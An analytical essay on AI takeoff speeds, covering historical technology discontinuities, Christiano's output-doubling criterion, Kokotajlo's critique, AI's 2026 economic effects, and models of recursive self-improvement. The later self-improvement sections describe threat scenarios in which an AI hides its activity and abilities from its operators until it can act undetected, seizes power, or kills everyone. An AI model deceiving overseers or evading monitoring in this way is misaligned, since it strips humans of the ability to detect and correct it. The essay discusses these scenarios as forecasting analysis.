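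In AI Impacts' 600-unit example, the quantity could have jumped to 800 in a single day, or it could have grown by 40 units a year for five years. The first would be a sudden increase in the level and the second a sudden increase in the growth rate, but both produce a discontinuity of 95 years, and we could distinguish them only with more frequent records.

Widely spaced records can make a change in growth rate look like a large jump. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and its growth rises from 2 units a year to a steady 20. After one year it reaches 620, which is ten years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is nine years and falls below the threshold. If the next record comes only after 20 years, the quantity has reached 1,000. That is 200 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is measured as 180 years.

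The printing press is a real example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates of how many books Western Europe produced each century. Production doubled every 104 years before Gutenberg introduced his press in the mid-fifteenth century and every 43 years afterwards, so growth per century rose from about twofold to about fivefold.

The method also finds a discontinuity of 180 years in 1500, but this means little because each figure covers a hundred years. The same series shows discontinuities of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before the printing press. The change of pace is easier to believe, though its size is uncertain because historians had to correct the manuscript figures heavily for lost and unevenly preserved books.

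Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show both a sudden jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* finds that the highest known superconducting temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986, when it reached 35 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old pace but took one, so the discontinuity is 140 years. From 1986 to 2015, when the series ends, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year.

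However, that faster average includes a long pause. Viktor Holm reports that the record at ordinary pressure reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there until March 2026, when researchers in Houston reached 151. Between those dates, the average gain was about 0.55 kelvin a year, close to the pace before 1986. The later record in AI Impacts' series belongs to a hydrogen compound that superconducts only under enormous pressure. If such materials count, superconductors had a lasting increase in their rate of progress; otherwise, they had a seven-year burst.

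The rate of progress can also jump without a jump in the level of technology. When jet-powered cars arrived, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. Yet no record came more than ten years ahead of a single linear trend through all the records, because drivers broke the record so often that each gain was modest.

Grace counted sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. If the connection is real, people who see a jump should expect further fast progress. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the connection must come from the method, which counts a faster pace between two distant records as a discontinuity.

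### Close up and from far away

All of this can make the idea of a jump seem arbitrary, because any change can look gradual or sudden depending on the time scale. On this objection, calling progress continuous or discontinuous only describes how we chart it. Shipbuilders put the *Great Eastern* together plate by plate, so on a fine enough scale its hull grew gradually. On a chart with one point every ten thousand years, people go from stone tools to computers in a single step.

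Whether a technology jumped is a factual question once people fix the metric, the time scale and the reference trend. The objection is correct that it has no answer before then. Suppose someone in 1855 had chosen the tonnage of the largest ship afloat, measured once a year, with growth of 0.43 percent a year as the trend and ten years of progress at that rate as the threshold. The half-built hull of the *Great Eastern* would not have counted, but its launch in 1858 would have been a clear discontinuity. A different chart could give a different answer without contradicting this one, because the question would be different.

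The choice of metric and time scale need not be arbitrary. The metric should measure what people care about, which for explosives might be destructive power per dollar or per bomber. The time scale should match how quickly people can respond. If a government needs a year to change its policy, a rise spread over a month is sudden for that government, even if it looks smooth on a daily chart.

People also need to make these choices before they see the result. Anyone who picks the curve afterwards can usually find one steep enough to hide a jump, or flat enough to make ordinary progress look like one. Committing to a curve beforehand also lets forecasters discover that it is wrong. A forecaster who had committed to the b = 3 hyperbola in 1855 would have found the *Great Eastern* only just over the ten-year threshold, and would have had to give up the curve by 1870 because it predicted infinitely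 large ships by then.

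## Judging takeoff by how fast world output doubles

Under Christiano's 2018 criterion, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If a one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 percent, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

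Christiano wanted to capture how much AI would change the world before the most powerful systems existed. He expected very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI and to already be transforming the economy by then. Governments and researchers would therefore face the last stage when everyone could already see that something extraordinary was happening. In the scenario he was arguing against, weaker AI has little effect, and growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of growth around 30 percent.

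Christiano set the ratio at four to one because he thought a fast takeoff would then be more abrupt than anything on record. AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions, both from before 3000 BC. Christiano conceded that they were exceptions but suspected that better data would make both accelerations look more gradual.

Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, made a large concession by giving his own criterion for it about a 30 percent chance of failing. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likewise reports that he saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff. In a later comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised the figure to 40 or 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was for scenarios that would narrowly fail the criterion, and he put the chance of a truly abrupt leap below 10 percent.

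### A smooth curve that fails and a stepped one that passes

A smooth curve can fail the criterion, so the criterion is not a test of continuity. It is easy to misread as one, partly because people came to use "slow" to mean "smooth," as Raemon complained.

On a hyperbola with exponent b, each doubling takes 2^b times as long as the one after it. If one doubling takes a year, the doubling just before it took 2^b years. Growth only ever speeds up on such a curve, so the four years just before the one-year doubling are the fastest four years available. Output doubles in those four years only if

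2^b ≤ 4, which means b ≤ 2

| b | Length of the doubling before the one-year doubling | Growth over the four years before it | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5 years | 4.4-fold | slow |
| 1 | 2 years | 3-fold | slow |
| 2 | 4 years | 2-fold | slow, just |
| 3 | 8 years | 1.65-fold | fast |

With b = 3, the eight-year doubling begins when output is growing by 3.6 percent a year, not far from today's pace. By the end of that doubling, growth has reached 29 percent a year, and output doubles again in the following year. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though one equation with fixed constants describes the whole path and neither output nor its growth rate ever jumps. The exponents Kremer and Roodman used for world output, 1 and 0.55, both give slow takeoffs.

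A takeoff can count as slow even if growth jumps twice. Suppose output stands at 100 and has been doubling every 20 years, growing 3.5 percent a year. In year 0 the doubling time drops overnight to four years, so output reaches 200 in year 4 and 238 in year 5. The doubling time then drops overnight to one year, and output reaches 476 in year 6. The four-year doubling ended before the one-year doubling began, so the takeoff is slow, even though the annual growth rate jumped from 3.5 to 19 percent and then to 100 percent.

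If the second jump had come in year 3, output would have grown by only 74 percent over the previous four years, and the same two jumps would have counted as a fast takeoff. The criterion does classify a single leap from 20-year to one-year doublings as fast, which is close to the scenario Christiano had in mind. But it measures how sharply doubling times shorten, which can happen with or without a step.

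### An AI sector near the boundary

The later comment also shows how a steadily growing AI sector could count as either a slow or a fast takeoff. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is the sum of AI output and all other output. Suppose also that AI output grows by a constant factor every year and the rest grows by 3 percent. In the table, the rest of the economy produces 100 when the first one-year doubling begins.

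| AI output each year | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 97 | 2.2-fold | slow |
| Quadruples | 49 | 1.7-fold | fast |
| Grows tenfold | 12 | 1.3-fold | fast |

The boundary lies at a factor of about 3.2. Christiano thought that AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected several things to make takeoff slower than this simple calculation implies. People and AI produce more together than they would separately, so AI adds a good deal to output before it can replace anyone. Computers and large experiments are also harder to multiply than AI workers, and investment in AI can't keep growing at its recent rate forever.

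However, AI systems might work mostly on AI research, which employs far fewer people than the economy as a whole. AI could then speed up its own development once it did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

Christiano also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would count as fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mainly on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. If takeoff will probably fall near the boundary between fast and slow, the label could depend on an accounting choice that doesn't matter to the people living through it.

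### Kokotajlo's objections

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that output is the wrong thing to watch. He thinks the event that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays, so there is little reason to expect the two at the same time.

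AI can speed up the whole economy only if it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies design new products and build factories to make them. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might not speed up the economy but could still make a political faction powerful. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so technology that could raise growth would never reach the market.

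Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. But in Roodman's series, growth averaged 0.2 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, more than twice the rate of the previous 1,500 years. A critic made a similar point in the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forum version of the essay. Kokotajlo replied that an observer would first have noticed the change around 1700, when it was already too late. His reply is fair, but in it he concedes that output had begun to accelerate. He also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

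Two of his scenarios separate the criterion from the things people hoped it would track:

- New technology takes years to spread. Profitable AI products and small accidents have alarmed everyone long before a dangerous system appears, but the products reach most of the economy only after AI has begun to improve extremely quickly. Growth goes from 3 to 300 percent a year without stopping at 30. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion, though people had plenty of warning.
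- A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Takeoff is slow by the criterion, and people had hardly any warning.

Kokotajlo would therefore define slow takeoff directly by the conditions that matter before a point of no return. In a slow takeoff, smaller failures would come before catastrophic ones, many different projects and kinds of AI would exist, people would be widely aware of the risk, and the world would already be in upheaval. He admits this definition is less precise than a doubling time.

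He also thinks that short timelines make a four-year doubling unlikely. Once superintelligence exists, he expects output to double in a year or less, so weaker AI would have to produce the four-year doubling first. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and output grew by 3 percent last year. For output to double over those four years, it would have to grow by 25 percent a year from today. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can therefore expect a fast takeoff by this criterion without having a view about whether AI progress is smooth.

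Yudkowsky has a stronger objection. In his main scenario, growth stays around 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone, so world output would give no warning. Astral Codex Ten explains that regulators could keep useful AI off the market in the meantime, and that a system planning to seize power might hide its abilities until it was ready.

### Why output is still worth measuring

Tests of AI ability can miss weaknesses that would limit economic output. An AI system might do brilliantly in examinations and still be unable to run an office for a week. Customers pay for completed work, so a large rise in output would mean that AI had overcome those weaknesses. A leap in one narrow skill couldn't double the world economy in four years.

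Christiano also argued that companies try to make AI more useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily. He expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, which would let companies deploy each generation before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but remained unconvinced.

Another argument for judging takeoff by output is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so growth should speed up somewhat before a takeover is possible. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, a figure he uses as an illustration, and that the tasks automated by then could include enough to cause a point of no return. His reply shows that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, but not that it probably would.

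World output also measures very large changes poorly. Suppose AI cuts the price of $50 worth of the goods in a fixed $100 basket to a tenth. The basket now costs $55, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI cuts those prices to a ten-thousandth instead, the basket costs just over $50, and the same money buys almost twice as much. Measured output differs little between the two cases because the goods that AI has not made cheaper account for most of the basket's cost.

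World output is therefore a good measure of broad economic effect but a poor early warning. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than world output, since investors can respond to products that don't exist yet. Investors can also misjudge those products.

### AI's effect on output in late 2026

So far AI has raised output mainly by increasing demand, through data centre construction and, even more, through a boom in share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) above its earlier trend. Most of the equipment was imported, and imports don't count towards US GDP, so the construction boom had raised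 GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the increase was about 0.6 percent.

These figures are cumulative increases in the level of GDP since mid-2024, not additions to annual growth. They come from a single model, as Furman stresses. Imported chips do count towards GWP, since another country produced them. But the US economy is only about a quarter of the world's, so even all the extra spending comes to about a third of one percent of world output.

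Stock prices have moved much more than output. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

A takeoff would need AI to raise what the economy can produce, and the evidence for that is thin. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large", and he leaves them out of his estimates. He told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that AI had perhaps added a total of half a percentage point to US productivity since 2019 (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not the 10 percent some in Silicon Valley hope for.

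Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more optimistic view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had started to benefit from earlier investments in AI. But economists at the Federal Reserve think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. One year of faster growth is also weak evidence of a liftoff, and the economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that US productivity growth had slowed again in 2026.

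The world economy still grows by about 3 percent a year. It would have to grow about six times as fast to double in four years, so we can't yet tell by Christiano's criterion whether takeoff will be slow or fast.

### How delayed adoption can hide smooth progress

New technology often takes decades to raise productivity. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, gives the example of electric power. Manufacturers had designed their factories around one large engine that drove all the machinery through belts. Electric motors made other designs possible, but the large productivity gains came only after 1914–17, when manufacturers redesigned their buildings and methods to suit the motors.

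AI may be following the same pattern, which economists call a J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises. Furman divides companies into three groups. Most don't yet use AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it, so for now they put in more hours without producing more. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and gained a great deal.

A delay in adopting AI doesn't make growth more sudden if the delay stays the same length. Suppose developers release a better AI system every year from year 0 to year 5, and each would raise world output by 20 percent once companies had fully adopted it. If adoption always takes six years, output grows by 20 percent a year from year 6 to year 11, doubling within four years. The acceleration comes six years after the AI progress that caused it but is just as gradual.

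Growth becomes sudden if the adoption delay shrinks. If the year-0 system takes six years to adopt, the year-1 system five, and so on down to one year for the year-5 system, all six take effect in year 6. Each multiplies output by 1.2, so output almost triples in a single year after six years of ordinary growth. Capability rose at the same pace in both cases, but takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion in the first and fast in the second.

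Delays could shrink like this if later systems handled adoption themselves, by redesigning workplaces, preparing applications to regulators and managing the construction of new factories. Real delays would vary by industry, which would spread the effect over more than a year. Furman thinks companies use only a fraction of what existing models can do, so a backlog already exists. How quickly that backlog raises output depends on whether AI can do the kind of reorganising that factory owners once had to do for electricity, or whether each company still has to work it out for itself.

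## Whether AI begins to improve itself suddenly or gradually

Economic growth can accelerate suddenly even if AI ability rises steadily, because companies may get quicker at adopting new systems. But AI progress could also speed up within months if AI systems went from helping a little with AI research to doing most of it. This would be a sudden start to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones.

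The start of recursive self-improvement depends partly on how people define it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds in its note *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research. By that definition, it began long ago. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI research that runs without people. Whether there is a step change in growth depends on how abruptly the feedback becomes strong.

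### Two equations and a switch

In 2008 Yudkowsky described the start of self-improvement as a change from one equation to another. His starting point is Moore's law, the observation that computers get exponentially faster, which he takes to mean a doubling about every 18 months. Human engineers think at a constant speed, so computing speed s depends on calendar time t:

s = e^t

One unit of t is about 26 months, the time in which speed grows by a factor of e, or 2.7.

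Now suppose the engineers themselves run on the computers they design. When the computers become twice as fast, the engineers do two years of work in one calendar year. Let y be the total working time the engineers have experienced. Computing speed now depends on y in the way it used to depend on t, so s = e^y. Since y accumulates at speed s,

dy/dt = e^y

Starting from y = 0, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t), and computing speed is 1/(1 − t). The first doubling of speed takes 13 months, the next takes six and a half, and speed becomes infinite after 26 months. Speed therefore grows hyperbolically, with b = 1. Growth looks less explosive if one plots y instead of speed. Ord shows that under an equation of this form, y grows more slowly than any hyperbola until the last moment, although it still reaches infinity.

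Bostrom's version divides the effort and skill that go into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Suppose people apply a constant optimisation power c, and intelligence I grows exponentially. Recalcitrance must then be falling as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = c·I. Once the system can apply its own intelligence to the task, optimisation power becomes c + I, and the equation becomes

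dI/dt = (c + I)·I

When I is large, this is close to dI/dt = I², which again gives a hyperbola with b = 1. *Modelling Continuous Progress* compares the two accounts and notes that computing speed in Yudkowsky's account follows the same rule.

In both accounts, the growth rate jumps when the first AGI starts work. In Bostrom's equation, it goes from c to c + I at once. The jump comes from the assumption that the system contributes nothing to its own improvement before AGI and contributes fully from then on. Neither growth law implies such a jump.

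### Martin's model of a gradual start

In 2020 Martin replaced the switch with a curve. A fraction f of the system's intelligence goes into improving it, and f depends on how intelligent the system already is:

dI/dt = (c + s·f(I)·I)·I

f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d·(I − I_AGI)))

The function f is a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1. It equals one half when intelligence reaches I_AGI, the level of AGI. Martin chose this shape assuming that self-improvement develops like most other technological abilities. The constant d sets how abruptly f rises, and s, which no longer stands for computing speed, sets how powerful self-improvement is. If d is infinite and s is 1, the model is the same as Bostrom's.

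The table below shows the growth rate of intelligence in multiples of c. Intelligence starts at 1, AGI is at 8, and c and s are both 1.

| Intelligence | Growth rate, abrupt start | Growth rate, gradual start (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 8 (AGI) | jumps from 1.0 to 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 17.0 | 16.7 |

Martin reports that AGI arrives at time 1.5 when d is 0.5, and only after time 2 when self-improvement starts abruptly. The settings in the table reproduce this, with AGI at 1.53 and 2.08. If intelligence doubles every 18 months without self-improvement, those two times correspond to 40 and 54 months.

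A gradual start gives people some warning before AGI but hardly any extra time afterwards. Intelligence goes to infinity about 3.5 months after AGI with the gradual start and 3.1 months after it with the abrupt one.

AGI arrives earlier with a gradual start because of how Martin built the comparison. The abrupt version excludes any help from AI before AGI, so any version that includes some help must reach AGI sooner. The different values of d also assume different present-day conditions. If d is only 0.1, a third of the system's intelligence goes into improving it at the start, and growth begins a third faster. As d approaches zero, that share, f, approaches one half at every level of intelligence. To represent no self-improvement, Martin had to set f to zero separately in the code.

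Martin also applies the model to the world economy, though he calls this an "irresponsible assumption". He sets s to 5 and scales time so that the economy would double every 23 years without self-improvement. With an abrupt start, the first two doublings take 23 years each and the third takes about one year. With a gradual start, the first three doublings take 9 years, 4 years and about one year. Only the gradual start therefore meets Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff.

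The post puts AGI at 3 in this example, but the reported doubling times fit 4. With AGI at 4, the equation gives doubling times of 9.1, 3.9 and 1.2 years for d = 0.5, and 23, 23 and 0.8 years for an abrupt start. With AGI at 3, self-improvement would begin partway through the abrupt version's second doubling and shorten it to 14 years.

In the gradual version, self-improvement already contributes so much at the start that the economy starts out growing at almost 6 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. This version therefore has no 23-year doubling and is not a continuation of today's economy. The contrast also depends on s being large. If s is 1, an abrupt start gives doublings of 23, 23, 3.5, 1.9 and 1.0 years, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion even though the growth rate jumps to five times its previous value.

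Martin calls the model very oversimplified. It treats intelligence as a single number with no upper limit, keeps human effort constant, and lets every improvement take effect at once. Its most important assumption is Bostrom's, that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use rough estimates that AI research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. If efficiency stands in for intelligence, each tripling of intelligence has taken more effort than the last, and recalcitrance has stayed roughly constant. The intelligence of a system that put all of it into improving itself would then grow exponentially, without an explosion.

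Martin has also suggested dividing f by I. The growth rate then rises from c to c + s and stays there, much as in Hanson's growth modes. The larger d is, the more abrupt this change.

### Why self-improvement doesn't imply a step

The two constants in Martin's model separate arguments that people often treat as one. If f equals 1 from the beginning, the system always puts all its intelligence into improving itself. If intelligence, c and s also all start at 1, intelligence goes to infinity after 0.69 units of time, or 18 months. This is faster than either version in the table, yet the growth rate never jumps. In the version with f divided by I, an abrupt start produces a step but no explosion.

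*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* names recursive self-improvement and a discontinuity in capability as the two key reasons people give for expecting a discontinuous takeoff. Recursive self-improvement by itself supports only the claim that growth would be fast. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Even if he was right, his argument concerns growth after such a machine exists. The case for a discontinuous takeoff also requires that the ability to improve AI appear abruptly, so that a slight advance past some level raises AI's contribution from very little to a great deal.

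### The case for a threshold

Yudkowsky makes that argument in comments on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, published with a conversation between the two (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). One of his reasons is that a system may need all its main parts before it works. He imagines that a chimpanzee's brain already has perception, memory for events, learned skills and a store of concepts, and that adding some capacity for reflection turns it into a human one. If AI developers found an equivalent last component, they could also scale up the system in a way evolution couldn't, by running it on 100 times as many chips. The larger system might have more brainpower than its designers.

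A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have less than 95 percent of the ability. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, but the original AlphaFold was not.

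These examples show that usefulness can jump when the underlying technology improves only a little. They are less clearly examples of self-improvement starting suddenly, because none of these inventions improved itself. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction fits self-improvement more closely.

Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's claim that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. He draws an analogy to a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms, releasing more neutrons that can split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, and Yudkowsky says there is "a very huge gap" in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, 100,000 neutrons would have dwindled to about 5 with a factor of 0.999 but grown to about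 2 billion with a factor of 1.001.

However, the growth rate doesn't jump at the threshold. When k is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows by only 0.1 percent per generation and takes 693 generations to double. This looks explosive in a reactor because a thousand generations can pass in about a second. Neutrons also multiply a lot below the threshold. Each neutron introduced from outside leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99, so a reactor builder who tracked these totals would know that the threshold was approaching.

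*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold for AI research. Its reproduction number compares how much a gain in AI ability speeds up later research with how much harder that research becomes as AI advances. A small extra gain in ability grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Even below 1, feedback from AI can still speed up research considerably.

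As in the reactor, growth changes smoothly as the reproduction number passes 1, so AI research could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the extra gain can grow. If a cycle takes half a year, the gain takes at least 3.6 years to double at a reproduction number of 1.1, but could double in half a year at a reproduction number of 2. Self-improvement would therefore start suddenly only if the number rose quickly from below 1 to well above it.

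Yudkowsky's most important example is human intelligence. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. When a process selects for one trait, that trait can improve gradually while another changes very quickly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects their usefulness to rise more evenly.

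Yudkowsky answers that the example is still evidence about the range of possible minds, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection turned an ape brain into a human one with a fairly small number of genetic changes. That brain evolved for tasks like making handaxes and outwitting rivals, but it can also do nuclear physics. This is good evidence that some small changes in design bring a huge number of new abilities. It doesn't show that AI developers will find such a change before they have built less general systems that already speed up AI research a good deal.

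Yudkowsky also describes how an AI system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability rose smoothly. A system that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait until it was confident of hiding everything, because they would probably catch it if it acted sooner. Its ability might rise from the first level to the second within two hours, and people would see nothing until the change was complete.

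### The case for a gradual start

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. AI should be able to speed up its own development slightly before it can do so significantly, and significantly before it can do so radically. In Martin's model, this means f is above zero and rising well before AGI.

Heavy investment makes a gradual start more likely. Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and spend a great deal of money on it. If it would be worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone six months earlier could have raised half as much to train one that could merely transform it. That developer would have had six months of enormous profits. Many companies would therefore try to exploit any large gap between one system and the next.

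Investment can fill a gap only if something useful can be built within it. Yudkowsky accepts that people would profit from earlier systems if technology, intelligence and its effects on the world all changed smoothly, but he thinks Christiano assumes this smoothness without showing it. Christiano replies that AI applications so far have depended relatively little on single key insights, and that he sees no reason for AGI to depend on them more.

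Christiano and Yudkowsky have the same disagreement about generality. Christiano thinks developers could already build AI able to keep learning without limit, but don't because it would be slow and wouldn't help performance much. He thinks that if generality became very useful, developers would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that the first general systems will be weaker than people, but he sees no reason why years would have to pass before someone gave such a system 100 times as much computing power.

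Evidence since 2021 favours Christiano on one point, because AI already speeds up AI research to some extent. In surveys collected by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimate that AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These estimates are unreliable, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that AI won't speed up AI research at all until AGI. They don't rule out a later threshold at which self-improvement suddenly accelerates.

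Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) adds two reasons to expect a gradual start. Training a new leading AI system takes about three months, so even a major discovery can't improve the next generation immediately. AI research also consists of many tasks, which AI will probably take over one after another. Automating chip design would be more gradual than automating software research, because there is less data on it and factories have to incorporate each new design. Chip production would be the most gradual, since new factories take years to build.

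Software research could still change quickly. When Forethought published the note, leading AI companies had only a few hundred people working on it. Once AI could do their jobs, the equivalent of millions of researchers might soon replace them. Estimates of the resulting speedup range from 2 to 20 times, but they are very speculative, partly because experiments and training runs would still take time.

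Part of this dispute is about time scale. Christiano writes that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement, and Yudkowsky thinks he is picturing a gap of years. Yudkowsky suggests a month, or possibly an hour. Either gap could occur on a smooth curve. With the gradual start in the table above, growth takes about eight months to go from 1.5 to 5 times its original rate. That would fit both Christiano's claim that AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot and Yudkowsky's view that the gap won't last years.

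### Where recent models put the switch

Recent models of takeoff differ in whether they include the start of self-improvement or begin after it. Davidson's 2023 model, the source of the three-year forecast in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, includes the start. Davidson divides AI research into many tasks and estimates the gap between the computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, that AI needs to do a fifth of them and what it needs to do them all. The same equations apply throughout, and research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. But the size of the gap is an assumption, much like d in Martin's model. If the gap is small, AI takes over the remaining tasks almost at once.

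*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group that includes Kokotajlo, also uses the same formulas before and after AI automates AI research. It starts with METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and extends it to an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After AI has replaced all human researchers, each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the last if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster, the acceleration can fade until more computing power is available.

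The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder in 26 percent of runs and within three years in 43 percent. Lifland raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent to allow for factors outside the model, such as AI that designs and builds hardware. None of these outcomes requires self-improvement to begin suddenly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, but an earlier date doesn't make the start more abrupt.

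METR's *Simpler AI Timelines Model* (2026) shows that a takeoff can be fast even if growth is slower than exponential. In most of its 40 sample runs, AI does 99 percent of AI research by the early to mid-2030s. The quality of AI software rises very quickly as this happens, but its percentage growth rate declines over time. Such a takeoff would be neither hyperbolic nor a switch to a lasting new growth rate.

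Other models begin after AI has automated AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress from the point when such systems come into use. It holds computing power constant and makes the amount of AI research labour proportional to the quality of AI software. The same feedback law governs all the progress it simulates, but the simulation starts too late to show whether AI took over the research in a week or in ten years.

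*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes full automation of software research in its main simulation, along with 5 percent automation in other sectors. In that simulation, growth reaches infinity within six years. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The result is evidence about speed at the assumed level of automation, but it doesn't show how suddenly the world would reach that level.

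Burtsev includes the start of AI self-improvement and varies only the strength of the feedback. The fraction of potential feedback that takes effect follows a logistic curve like Martin's and is one half today. The constant a sets how much research could speed up as AI improves if all the feedback took effect.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
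| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev offers these as illustrations and chose the 24 years in the first row to fit expert surveys. The logistic curve is equally steep in every row, so the shorter times come entirely from stronger feedback. In the two fastest cases, the reproduction number starts above 1, at 1.5 and 3.75, so it does not have to rise past that threshold. With a = 3, it rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below 1 before AGI. The model therefore produces a transition from AGI to superintelligence in under six months without a sudden start.

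Ord describes how a gradual start could still lead to a new growth mode. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle of improvement gets shorter, and growth accelerates beyond the pace set by humans. Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth could settle at a much faster exponential rate and later level off as AI approaches some limit.

A sudden speedup could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI reduces the second to 1 unit. The total falls from 100 to 51, which almost doubles efficiency. Eliminating the second process would then raise efficiency by only another 2 percent. Progress would slow again until AI could improve the first process too.

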